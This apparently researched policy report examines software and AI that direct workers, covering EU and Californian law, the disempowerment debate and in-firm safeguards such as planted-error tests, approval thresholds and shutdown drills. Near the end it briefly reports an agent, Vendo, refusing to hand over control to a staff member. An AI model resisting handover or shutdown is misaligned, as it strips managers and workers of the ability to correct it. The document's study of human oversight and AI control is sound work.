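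Much of the remaining disagreement is about whom or what an "aligned" AI would serve. Davidson thinks leaders with truthful AI advisers would see their own disempowerment coming and prevent it. Kulveit expects a government's AI to serve the government as an institution, with officials approving whatever it recommends. If it served the president personally, he argues, the country would be moving towards a dictatorship, which citizens and the rest of the state would resist.

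Concentration of power among a few people is the better supported of the two outcomes and the easier to reverse. Voters can tax or regulate a small group of owners, and courts can hold their companies liable, as long as those institutions still work. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal study of liability for AI agents, responds to the fear of disempowerment by noting that the returns from automation "will flow *somewhere*" and that much of the remedy has to be political.

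### Would people notice in time?

Davidson suggests that a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and respond, with AI to help them. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, goes further and criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He argues that they include only feedback loops that make matters worse, when people also organise, fight back and change their minds about a technology. The housekeepers in Las Vegas organised and fought back over a single app. Jedlička's criticism makes a smooth decline seem less likely, but it doesn't show that those who resist would win. He also includes lock-in among the forces that could shape the outcome.

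Kulveit and colleagues had anticipated part of this, arguing that companies can use wealth from AI to influence laws and public opinion, which weakens the institutions people would use to resist. In a later essay, *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit compares the usual replies to a shell game, because critics rely on the state to fix the economy and on culture to keep the state in line, although all three would need people less. Taxing AI to support people who no longer earn wages, for example, makes them depend on the state. A reply to Davidson on Kulveit's behalf illustrated the risk with a pensioner, who may starve if they lose their pension, whereas somebody who loses their savings can still work.

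To detect a decline in human authority early, Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how many major company decisions are made mainly by AI systems and how much money AI spends without supervision. The count of decisions would not distinguish careful human approval from a quick signature, and figures for AI-led research at AI developers have the same limitation. Companies would find it harder to disguise how long they could keep running with the software switched off.

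## What does the law require when software directs workers?

Most countries allow employers to use software to plan work, assign it and tell people how to do it. Legal limits apply mainly when a decision threatens somebody's job or income. In the European Union, people who work through apps have stronger rights against such software than ordinary employees do, at least on paper.

Software scores Mira, a hypothetical warehouse worker, each week on how many items she picks an hour. After three weeks of low scores, it cuts her shifts for the next month from 20 to 12, reducing her pay by 40 per cent. Nobody reviews the cut before the rota goes out. Whether this is legal depends on where she works, whether she is an employee or gets her shifts through an app, and sometimes whether the software counts as AI.

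| Law | Whom it protects | Which systems it covers | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), EU | Anyone whose personal data an organisation uses | Any that process personal data | In force since 2018 |
| Platform Work Directive, EU | People who work through digital labour platforms | Automated monitoring and decisions, with or without AI | Four states met the deadline |
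| AI Act, EU | Employees, applicants and the self-employed | AI that hires, evaluates, promotes or dismisses people, or assigns tasks by their behaviour or traits | Main duties postponed to December 2027 |
| SB 947, California | Employees | Software whose output employers use to discipline or dismiss | Starts in July 2027 |

In most of Europe, then, the GDPR is the only one of these laws that Mira could use today.

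### The missed deadline

The GDPR applies directly, but each member state has to write a directive into its own law. A worker generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until the state has done so. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, gave states until 2 December 2026. All but four missed that date, according to Stawiska's *Only four EU countries met the deadline* (2026).

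Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had passed their laws on gig workers' rights by 1 December, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). The fourth country to do so appears to be Lithuania, based on *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026). Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. The delay affects many of the about 43 million people in the EU who work through apps.

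The EU's Court of Justice can fine member states that are late in writing a directive into national law. In 2025 it fined Germany €34 million for missing the deadline on a directive that protects whistleblowers. Such fines put pressure on governments, but none of the money goes to the workers who went without protection.

In 2026, the International Labour Organization's conference adopted a treaty on platform work that countries outside the EU may eventually follow. The treaty binds only the countries that ratify it. Simet and Bacciarelli of Human Rights Watch want governments to ratify it.

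### What employers have to disclose

Under the GDPR, an employer that uses software alone to make significant decisions must tell the people affected that it does so and give them meaningful information about the logic involved. Dutch regulators fined Uber €10 million in 2023 for failing to inform its drivers properly, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from CNIL, the French data protection authority.

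The Platform Work Directive requires more. According to the National Law Review, a platform must notify workers in writing by their first working day, before any change that affects their working conditions, and whenever they ask. The notice must cover the main parameters behind automated decisions and the relative importance of each. That should include something like the penalty that decided whether Ana or Ben got the heavy job in the earlier example, although a platform could describe it too vaguely for either of them to recognise.

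The AI Act will require employers to notify ordinary employees and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system, but this duty does not apply yet. Some countries already go further. Since 2021, Spain has required employers of every kind to tell works councils, the elected bodies that represent employees, which parameters and rules their algorithms use for decisions about working conditions.

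The AI Act covers less than its table entry may suggest. A program that follows only rules written by people generally isn't AI under the Act. The app that ranks hotel rooms in Las Vegas would probably fall outside the high-risk category even if it used AI, because it doesn't assign rooms according to each housekeeper's behaviour.

### Limits on data and on targets

The directive bars platforms from processing data about workers' emotional state or private conversations, and from collecting data while somebody is neither working nor offering to work, according to a summary by Lexgo, a Belgian legal news site. Under the GDPR, all employers may collect only the data they need for a stated purpose. The AI Act has also banned most AI that infers workers' emotions since February 2025. California now bans using AI to monitor or predict workers' emotional states, according to *California just passed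 the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (Merchant, 2026).

None of these rules would stop the warehouse from recording how fast Mira picks, since that is plainly about her job. Aloisi and De Stefano point out more generally that a system can comply with data protection law and still impose unreasonable targets, unfair schedules and excessive pressure.

Fewer laws limit the targets themselves. California's warehouse-quota law, in force since 2022, requires large warehouses to give workers a written description of each quota. Employers can't enforce a quota that leaves no time for meal breaks or the toilet, and workers can ask for 90 days of data on their own speed. New York, Minnesota, Washington and Oregon have passed similar laws. These laws protect breaks, but an employer may still set a target that leaves Mira exhausted by the end of a shift, even if she takes every break.

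Chinese regulators went further in 2021 guidance that told food-delivery platforms not to set couriers' targets with the "strictest algorithm", and to choose more moderate order numbers and delivery times. This resembles the Finnish union representative's objection to timing only the fastest worker. China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms also require platforms that dispatch workers to protect those workers' pay and rest.

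The Platform Work Directive applies the same idea more broadly. It bars platforms from using automated systems in ways that put undue pressure on employees or endanger their health. Courts will have to decide how much pressure is undue.

### When a person has to decide

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, when a law authorises it, or when the person explicitly consents. An employer that relies on the contract or on consent must still let the person give their side, contest the decision and have a human intervene. Regulators are wary of consent from employees, who can't easily say no to their employer.

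Losing 40 per cent of her pay would almost certainly count as a significant effect on Mira. It is harder to determine whether the decision is based "solely" on automated processing. The warehouse could require a supervisor to click "approve" before the cut takes effect. If that click counts as enough human involvement, Article 22 does not apply, even though the supervisor's authority is only formal and the software makes the decision in practice.

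A bank refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a low score. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a number and that the bank had made the decision. In December 2023 the Court of Justice held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. By that reasoning, an outside vendor's score that almost always determines who gets shifts could fall under Article 22 of the GDPR even if a manager signs the rota. It is less clear whether the same reasoning applies when the employer calculates the score itself, because SCHUFA and the bank were separate companies.

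In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on Uber's deactivation of several drivers' accounts for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their involvement was little more than symbolic, so Article 22 applied. In related rulings, the court treated Uber's automatic assignment of rides and the fraud scores of Ola, another ride-hailing company, as automated decisions that drivers could ask the companies to explain. These rulings matter for instruction tools because they cover the everyday assignment of work as well as the loss of an account.

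In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 under the same article for deactivating drivers automatically, CNIL reported. Some drivers were suspected of fraud and others had low customer ratings. The authority found that there was no human intervention. Uber denies that it ever automated permanent deactivations and says that suspensions over suspected fraud were usually brief, according to a report carried by Euronext.

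Uber also called the fine disproportionate, pointing out that only 126 drivers lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Uber fined 825 million euros over automated suspensions*. But the case also included temporary suspensions and covered 2018 to 2022, so dividing the fine by 126 gives a misleadingly high figure of about €6.5 million a driver. Drivers might complain about the delay, since the fine came six years after the 2020 complaint on behalf of more than 170 of them that began the case.

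The Platform Work Directive closes some of the gaps in Article 22. Only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, or make any other decision that does equivalent harm. A platform can't avoid this rule by pointing to a contract or the worker's consent. The platform must also have enough staff to oversee its systems. EU-OSHA (2024), the EU's agency for safety and health at work, notes that these staff must have the necessary competence, training and authority, including the right to override automated decisions.

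Britain has moved in the other direction. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 generally allows significant decisions without meaningful human involvement, except where they use sensitive data such as health records. The employer must tell the worker about the decision, let them contest it, and let them ask for a human to step in. Mira's warehouse could therefore let software cut her shifts and offer human review afterwards.

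None of these laws sets a minimum time for reviewing a case or a maximum number of cases per reviewer. In Wiles and colleagues' experiment, managers missed most planted errors even when checking was their whole task. A reviewer with the right training but too many cases may therefore comply with the law without giving Mira much protection.

### California's "No Robo Bosses" law

In 2025, California's legislature passed SB 7, which would have barred employers from relying primarily on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers without human oversight, according to *CA Legislature OK's McNerney's 'No Robo Bosses Act'*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. He shared some of the concern about harm to workers but objected that businesses would have to send notices even about innocuous tools.

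McNerney came back in February 2026 with SB 947, as Crowell & Moring's *California SB 947* (2026) describes. Legislators then narrowed it several times. The successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show what they took out:

- App-based workers lost their protection when "worker" became "employee" and the rules on deactivating accounts disappeared.
- Workers would have received a copy of the last 12 months of their data, but now get only a description of it.
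- An earlier version let workers sue their employers for violations.

Newsom signed SB 947 on 30 September. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), sets rules according to how much an employer relies on the software. An employer may not rely solely on it to discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer that relies on it primarily must give the employee written notice and have a person corroborate the decision. An employer that relies on it less has neither duty.

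An employer could claim that the software played a minor part in a decision. The law partly addresses this. Once somebody shows that the employer used such a system for the decision, the employer has to prove either that it didn't primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. Lack of primary reliance would be hard to prove if a supervisor approves every recommendation within seconds.

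A bigger weakness of the corroboration rule is that the reviewer may use not only personnel files, witness interviews or the employee's work, but also "data that was collected or used to produce the ADS output" (ADS means automated decision system). If the system marks Mira down for slow scan times, the reviewer can confirm this by looking at the same scan times. That would catch a calculation error, but it wouldn't show that the system had been sending her to the most distant shelves, just as the time stamps of the Finnish waste trucks didn't show that a route was bad.

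No comparable federal law exists, though members of Congress have introduced bills on automated dismissal, workplace surveillance and warehouse quotas. Annette Bernhardt of the UC Berkeley Labor Center told Merchant that before California acted, there were "literally no rules of the road" for electronic monitoring and algorithmic management. Her statement leaves out the existing warehouse quota laws, though those cover only one industry.

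### Explanation and review

A right to an explanation is most useful when the software is often wrong. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, cutting off their access to work. Companies later cleared nearly half of these workers of wrongdoing, or roughly one in seven of everyone surveyed. People who answer such a survey may have had worse experiences than most, and these figures don't show how many of the workers who weren't cleared deserved to be deactivated.

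Under the Platform Work Directive, a platform that restricts a worker's account must give the worker written reasons no later than the day the restriction takes effect. The worker can ask for a review, and the platform has two weeks to reply. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it, or pay compensation if it can't.

The GDPR has no equivalent duty to send reasons with each decision, so an employee usually has to ask. The employer normally has a month to respond. In 2025 the Court of Justice ruled on the case of an Austrian woman who was refused a mobile phone contract because of her credit score. It held that a company must explain intelligibly how it actually used the person's data, and that handing over a complicated formula isn't enough. The AI Act will add a right to an explanation of a high-risk system's role in significant decisions, including those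 a person makes with its help.

Each of these rights concerns one person's case, so using them would not explain a pattern, such as why a restaurant's software always puts the same person at the bar. Someone would have to compare many workers' records, which is easier for a union or a works council than for one worker.

### Consultation

The Platform Work Directive requires platforms to consult workers' representatives before they introduce or substantially change automated systems. The representatives can bring in an expert, and the platform must pay for one if it has more than 250 workers in the country. Platforms must also provide a channel where workers can talk to each other privately, which Finnish couriers already do informally.

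An ordinary employee's position depends mostly on national law. German works councils have one of the strongest rights, because employers need their agreement before introducing technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board decides. The council at Mira's warehouse could refuse to agree to the scoring system unless a low score led to training before any loss of shifts.

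Under the AI Act, an employer only has to inform workers. Aloisi and De Stefano argue that hearing about a system shortly before it is installed gives workers no real influence, and that unions should be able to bargain over its design. The Las Vegas housekeepers' union bargained over an app's design without any law on algorithms, but only after the app was in use.

SB 947 lets a union waive the law for its members if their collective agreement does so explicitly and provides its own protection from algorithmic management. A strong union might use this to get better terms than the law offers. But the law doesn't specify how good the replacement protection must be, so a weak union might give up the legal protection for a vague promise.

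### Who pays when the system is wrong?

An employer's financial risk varies widely between these laws. GDPR fines can reach 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, which explains the size of Uber's fine. Under the AI Act, breaking the rules on high-risk systems can cost up to 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million. SB 947 sets a civil penalty of $500 per violation, so one violation for each of 100 employees would cost a company $50,000. California's Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor can also seek punitive damages in court, which could make a serious case much more expensive.

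Employees in California can't bring these cases themselves, so the law's deterrent effect depends on how many complaints the authorities take up. If they pursue one violation in 20, the expected civil penalty is $25 per violation. In the model of the two delivery companies, liability that low wouldn't stop either company from dropping human review.

An employer that buys software keeps some legal responsibility for its use. Under the GDPR, the employer is still responsible for decisions about its staff, and under the AI Act it must follow the vendor's instructions and assign competent people to oversee the system. The vendor must design the system so that people can oversee it. New EU product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product but don't cover the loss of shifts.

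Older laws can matter more than any of these. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that Deliveroo's system broke discrimination law by reducing riders' access to shifts after they missed work, even if they were ill or on strike. If Mira's scores had fallen because of a disability or a pregnancy, she might have a similar claim, whether or not her employer's software counted as AI.

### Mira's lost shifts under two contracts

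Mira might get her warehouse shifts through an app that counts as a digital labour platform, in a country that has adopted the directive, or the warehouse might employ her directly.

| | Through a platform | As an ordinary employee in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of the scoring system | In writing, by her first working day | Under the GDPR if software alone decides; more under the AI Act from December 2027 |
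| Who must decide on the cut | A person, if it restricts her account or does equivalent harm | A person, if it would otherwise be fully automated, but with exceptions |
| Reasons | In writing by the day of the cut, under the same condition | Mostly on request |
| Time limit for a reply | Two weeks | Normally one month |
| Changes to the system | Platform must consult representatives | Depends on national law |

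Platform workers' rights under the directive look much better, but several of them depend on whether a cut in shifts does as much harm as a restricted account. A drop from 20 shifts to 12 at once probably does. The platform could instead cut Mira's schedule by two shifts each week for four weeks, giving each shift to someone with a higher score who had asked for it. She would lose the same eight shifts, but no single decision would look serious. The Amsterdam rulings on ride assignment suggest that judges might look at the system as a whole. Until a court rules on such a case under the directive, neither Mira nor the platform can be sure whether a gradual cut counts.

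As an employee, she faces the same uncertainty and also has to show that no person was meaningfully involved, which is difficult when only the employer has the logs. But she has other protections that a platform worker may lack. If her contract guarantees 20 shifts a month, the employer generally can't cut them because of a score, whether a person or software calculated it. For many employees, a contract with guaranteed hours would be more useful than a right to human review.

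In California, her case would depend on whether losing shifts counts as discipline. SB 947 doesn't define the term, so an employer could call the cut a scheduling decision. The state's privacy regulations may help, because from January 2027 they cover how larger businesses assign work when software replaces human judgement. They mainly entitle her to notice and information about the decision. If she worked through an app as a contractor, SB 947 wouldn't apply.

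### Too many rules, or too few?

Employers complain about cost and overlapping rules. The employers' law firm CDF Labor Law wrote in *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) that SB 947's duties "will be layered on top of the existing regulations". The California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 7. In Europe, Parekh and Bell warned in *EU Platform Work Directive* of uncertainty because each state can implement the directive differently. The employers' federation BusinessEurope has argued that EU law already deals with algorithmic management.

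The complaint about overlap is partly justified. A European platform that uses AI to assign work will eventually have to provide information under three laws, each with its own definitions. Legislators can reduce the overlap without weakening workers' rights. SB 947 partly does this by excusing employers that send its notice from sending a similar one under most other state laws, though not under the privacy regulations.

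The time that human review takes depends on which decisions require it. Suppose Mira's warehouse has 1,000 pickers who each work 20 shifts a month. Reviewing all 20,000 assignments for two minutes each would take 667 hours, or about four full-time staff. Reviewing only the 50 largest cuts for half an hour each would take 25 hours, which a warehouse of that size could probably manage. This is a good reason to limit compulsory review to serious decisions. But the limit also leaves most of the software's everyday instructions without review, so workers have to rely more on the rules on targets and consultation for protection.

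Unions and many labour lawyers want the EU to extend the platform rules to all workplaces. Aloisi and De Stefano propose that employers assess a system's risks before and during its use, that workers get independent human review, and that employers be required to suspend harmful systems. The reviewer's independence would be new, because the directive lets a platform review its own decisions. The argument for wider coverage is convincing, because it makes little sense for Mira to get written reasons when an app cuts her shifts and perhaps none when a warehouse does it with the same software.

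The Commission may soon propose something of the kind in its planned Quality Jobs Act, which would include a chapter on algorithmic management. The Commission's *Future of Work in Europe* states that algorithmic management must be transparent and subject to human oversight, which the GDPR and the AI Act already require in many cases. Executive Vice-President Roxana Mînzatu hoped the Commission would adopt the proposal in early December 2026, but none seems to have appeared by 5 December. A proposal would then need the approval of the Parliament and member states. Susanna Salovaara, who runs the Brussels office of two Finnish union confederations, told Demokraatti in *Pomoni on algoritmi* (2026) that she feared the political climate would weaken the rules.

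## Which safeguards inside firms have been tried, and do they work?

The law does not regulate most everyday instructions, so workers and managers depend largely on rules that firms set for themselves. Nearly 90 per cent of managers in the OECD employer survey said their firm had at least one measure for governing its tools, such as guidelines, software audits, an ethics officer or a complaints channel. Guidelines were the most common, at between 46 and 91 per cent of firms. The survey did not measure how well any of these worked, and it counted guidelines whether or not anyone followed them.

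### Letting workers help design the system

*Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management* (Milanez, 2025) reports an experiment for the OECD on what consultation can achieve when a firm introduces a system. Workers at three German manufacturing firms used a simulated algorithmic management system, which the researchers altered in ways that affected both productivity and job quality.

Workers, managers and works council representatives discussed possible designs and agreed on one. They judged that it kept the firm's productivity gains and improved the workers' jobs.

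This is plausible, because some changes that matter a lot to staff are only a small loss to the firm. When Ana and Ben took turns at the heavy job in the earlier example, the firm lost four minutes in 86. A simulation can show both sides the size of such a loss before they argue about it.

But people who have just negotiated a compromise have a reason to think well of it, and a simulation misses any outcome its designers didn't model, such as how many workers quit. A stronger test would use the agreed design at some sites and management's original design at others, then compare output and staff turnover a year later. Milanez also calls for research with more participants, industries and countries.

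German managers have reason to compromise because they often need the works council's agreement. The CHRO Association, a body for heads of human resources, warns its members that a signed agreement binds the employer for a set term and takes months to end. Where workers have no such rights, management might hold the same discussion and then ignore it.

Legal rights may not be enough, though. *Building Worker Voice and Power in AI Decisions* (2026) compares how works councils at three German technology companies tried to influence the adoption and use of AI tools. All three work under the same national law, so comparing them can help identify what else a council needs. Knowledge may be one such need, since a council can hardly bargain over a penalty in the objective function if it doesn't know the penalty exists. *Between control and participation* (Krzywdzinski, 2024) examines what each side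 knew when a German firm introduced algorithmic management, and how much power this knowledge gave them.

Virginia Doellgast of Cornell University and her co-authors found that negotiations over AI are more effective where employers can't easily leave the arrangement. A council that can block a scoring system has less power if the firm can send the work to a contractor with no council.

Surveys support the OECD experiment's findings, but more weakly. OECD surveys on AI at work link consultation and training to better outcomes for workers. TUAC cites Nordic evidence that algorithmic management does less harm where workers have substantial influence over company decisions. According to German figures quoted by the CHRO Association, 53 per cent of works councils help to introduce AI, and staff at those firms accept it more readily. Firms that already get on well with their staff may be more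 likely to involve the council, which could explain part of these results. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Worker Voice and AI Adoption*, a research project on German works councils, describes the effect of worker representation on AI as largely unstudied.

It also matters whom a firm consults. TUAC noted of the OECD survey that firms mainly consult managers. A supervisor may welcome an app that saves her an hour of planning and not think to ask whether her staff want to keep choosing the order of their work.

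### One person to answer for the system, and fewer decisions to approve

Managers' most common complaint to the OECD was that nobody knew who was accountable for a wrong decision. Naming one person for each system would settle that, but the firm has to pick the right person. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a condition called tracing, which requires that the system's behaviour lead back to someone who understood it and could influence it. A shift supervisor who can't edit the penalties doesn't meet this condition. Naming her would give the firm somebody to blame without identifying whoever sets the weights.

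The evidence for naming someone as responsible is indirect. In the "AI employee" experiment, some managers took less responsibility for the work and also caught fewer errors. Clearer responsibility might reverse that, but the experiment didn't test it.

Even the right person can't study a thousand decisions a week, and approval thresholds are meant to solve this problem. Small decisions go through automatically and larger ones wait for a person. A simple rule is to review a decision when

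p × h > c

where p is the chance that the decision is wrong, h is the harm if it is, and c is the cost of checking. If checking costs £5, a cut in shifts with a 2 per cent chance of doing £2,000 of harm is worth checking (£40 is more than £5). A change to a tea break with a 10 per cent chance of doing £5 of harm isn't. The rule assumes that the reviewer would catch the mistake. A firm can also reduce h directly, as Andon Labs did by guaranteeing its shop staff's pay.

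Thresholds work better if the software indicates which decisions are doubtful. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To make the results 76 per cent reliable, people had to review 39.2 per cent of one system's work and 29.6 per cent of the other's. The second system was probably better at signalling its likely mistakes, and a firm that compared the two on accuracy alone would have missed this.

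A threshold can also fail if it applies to each decision separately. Requiring a person's approval for any cut of more than four shifts would not protect Mira, the warehouse worker, from losing two a week. The rule should apply to the total number of shifts she loses over a month or more.

Some decisions can't wait for approval. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which deals with AI that writes and tests software, suggests keeping a decision out of the approval queue if a competent reviewer would need longer than the time available. Instead, people would set limits in advance and the system would act within them. That suits ride-hailing dispatch, where the next batch of requests arrives within seconds.

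### Freedom to disagree, and a record of it

Workers gain little from a right to override if using it lowers their scores, as refusing rides did for Uber drivers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that when a firm measures workers by output, overriding should not hurt their careers. If a warehouse picker with a target of 100 items an hour loses six minutes because she refuses to enter a blocked aisle, her target for that hour should fall to 90.

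Direct tests of this protection are hard to find. In a 2018 study cited in the same work, Stevenson found that judges in Kentucky at first adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations, then drifted back towards their old habits. People who are free to disagree with a tool may therefore do so more over time, whether or not they are right.

*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for review that looks like control but isn't. It recommends checking whether reviewers have the time, evidence, authority and protection they need, and whether they have been able to change outcomes. A firm can check the last of these only if it records who changed each decision and why.

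Most of the difficulty is in checking the decisions that reviewers left unchanged. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests asking reviewers to give a reason when they agree as well as when they disagree, then auditing a sample of the agreements. Reviewers can also write down their own judgement before they see the software's. The same work cites a study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer, and a judgement recorded beforehand would show when this happens. But making that judgement first takes about as long as doing the job without the software, so most firms could do this only for a sample of decisions.

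*Builder, Defender, Breaker* treats an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate as someone who isn't reviewing. This is a sensible warning sign if there are enough cases. If 2 per cent of recommendations are wrong, a batch of 100 will contain no errors about 13 per cent of the time (0.98¹⁰⁰), and in those batches a perfect reviewer would have nothing to override. For a batch of 300, the chance of no errors is about 0.2 per cent.

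### Testing reviewers with planted errors

A firm can measure its reviewers more directly by planting known errors among the real recommendations. Suppose it plants 60 and the reviewers catch 45, or 75 per cent. If 2 per cent of 1,000 real recommendations are wrong, there are 20 real errors, and the number that slip through is about

20 × (1 − 0.75) = 5

Sixty planted errors give only a rough estimate of the catch rate, which could plausibly be anywhere from 63 to 85 per cent. At those rates, about three to seven of every twenty errors get through.

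The firm usually won't know that 2 per cent of recommendations are wrong, but it can use the test to estimate the figure. If reviewers catch three-quarters of the planted errors and find 15 real ones, there were probably about 20 real errors in total. This works only if real errors are as easy to catch as planted ones. If reviewers catch just half of the real errors, there were about 30, and they missed 15 rather than five.

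Planted errors can be easier to catch than real ones because they are larger. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings in which the researchers had planted errors. The experts caught 29 per cent of the planted errors that were off by two points, 41 per cent of those off by three and 55 per cent of those off by four. A firm that plants mostly large errors will therefore overrate its reviewers. Planted errors also tend to be altered figures, which a reviewer can compare with the files, whereas a real error, such as a rota that ignores the time of the last bus, may not contradict anything on file.

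Planting errors also makes errors more common, which may change how reviewers behave. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this on an AI reviewer, a Claude model, which checked drafts that had either one wrong figure or none. The researchers told the reviewer that looking up a figure took three minutes and that missing an error would lose ten hours. Checking a whole draft took nine lookups, or 27 minutes, so it saved time on average only if more than 4.5 per cent of drafts were wrong (27 ÷ 600). When the researchers told the reviewer the true error rate, it checked more as the rate rose.

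People may well do the same. Adding 60 planted errors to 1,000 recommendations raises the error rate from 2 to about 7.5 per cent. With the costs in that experiment, thorough checking would be worthwhile during the test but not in normal weeks, so the firm would measure reviewers at their most careful. Spreading the 60 errors over 12,000 recommendations would raise the error rate only to about 2.5 per cent.

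Planted errors can also be harder to catch than real ones. A supervisor may notice that a real rota gives Monday night to someone who has an evening class, but she won't know the people in an invented case. Staff also complain about real mistakes, but not about planted ones, because the firm has to withdraw those before they affect anyone. Firms can partly solve this by planting copies of old mistakes that were discovered months later, though this leaves out mistakes that nobody ever found.

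The firm should also count false alarms. Experts in the *EduPanel* study wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the AI's correct ratings. At that rate, reviewers in the example would flag 98 of the 980 correct recommendations alongside the 15 real errors, and most of their overrides could make decisions worse.

Firms that use AI to decide what people review need to test the AI and the reviewers together. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that AI developers plant flaws and count how many get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. If the monitor sends 80 per cent of errors to the reviewers and they catch 75 per cent of those, they catch 60 per cent overall. Eight out of 20 errors would get through, even though the reviewers are as good at spotting errors as they were before the monitor chose what they saw.

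### Stopping a system mid-task

A review of finished work comes too late if an agent has already told 50 people to stay at home. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people need to supervise agents while they run, because checking outputs misses some errors and nobody can test every sequence of actions beforehand.

People also have to be able to stop an agent quickly. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* proposes timing three stages: from the agent's action to the alert, from the alert to a person's review, and from the review to the fix. In a hypothetical case, an agent reassigns 40 shifts an hour. The alert comes after six minutes, a manager opens it three hours later, and she takes another 24 minutes to stop the agent, which by then has changed 140 shifts. An alert twice as fast would have prevented two of those changes, and opening it within an hour would have prevented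 at least 80. If the alert had paused the agent automatically, only four shifts would have changed.

All these safeguards depend on the agent obeying. Microsoft addressed this problem in Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a 37-page draft published on 14 September 2026 for the models it develops itself. In Reuters's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026), Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, called it a constitution of sorts for future models. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft ranks human control above finishing a task. Models must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around a rule. An agent that followed this code would leave a shift empty rather than break a limit on working hours.

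Microsoft's code of conduct is still a proposal. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the company opened it to public consultation and intends it to guide model development in 2027 and beyond. Nobody yet knows how reliably a model trained on the code would follow it when a deadline is close.

Even if a model accepts shutdown, the employer would also have to specify who may order it. This was unclear when Vendo refused to hand over to a member of staff. Stopping the agent may leave a shop with half a rota, so the shop needs a copy of the last approved version and someone who can finish the new one by hand. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends that reviewers regularly practise without the machine. A hotel could work from paper lists one morning a month to check which staff can still do so.

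### How strong the evidence is

The table ranks the measures from the best supported to the least. Even the first has only modest support.

| Measure | Evidence | What it mainly protects |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting workers on the design | One laboratory experiment with self-judged outcomes, plus surveys and cases | Workers' discretion |
| Planting errors | Experiments show that it reveals weak review, but not that review then improves | Managers' authority |
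| Approval thresholds | Measured review workloads for AI systems, not for decisions about staff | Managers' authority |
| Recording judgements and changes | Indirect, from people misled by wrong answers | Managers' authority, and workers' ability to contest decisions |
| Naming an answerable person | Indirect, from the "AI employee" experiment | The ability to take control back, if that person can change the system |
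| Overriding without penalty | Mostly argument and individual cases | Discretion of whoever holds the right |
| Stopping a system mid-task | Argument and a draft code | The ability to take control back |

The stop comes last partly because it is hard to study. A firm rarely needs it and may discover only in an emergency that it doesn't work. That is a reason to practise using it, since a drill is less disruptive than finding out during a busy weekend that nobody can write a rota.

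Measures that protect managers can also leave workers with less discretion. Hotel supervisors who get more time to review room lists and a firm right to change them may regain real authority over the software, but housekeepers will still clean the rooms in an order somebody else chose. To let housekeepers choose the order, a hotel has to put that option in the software's settings, as the hotel in the UpKeep study did after bargaining with the union.
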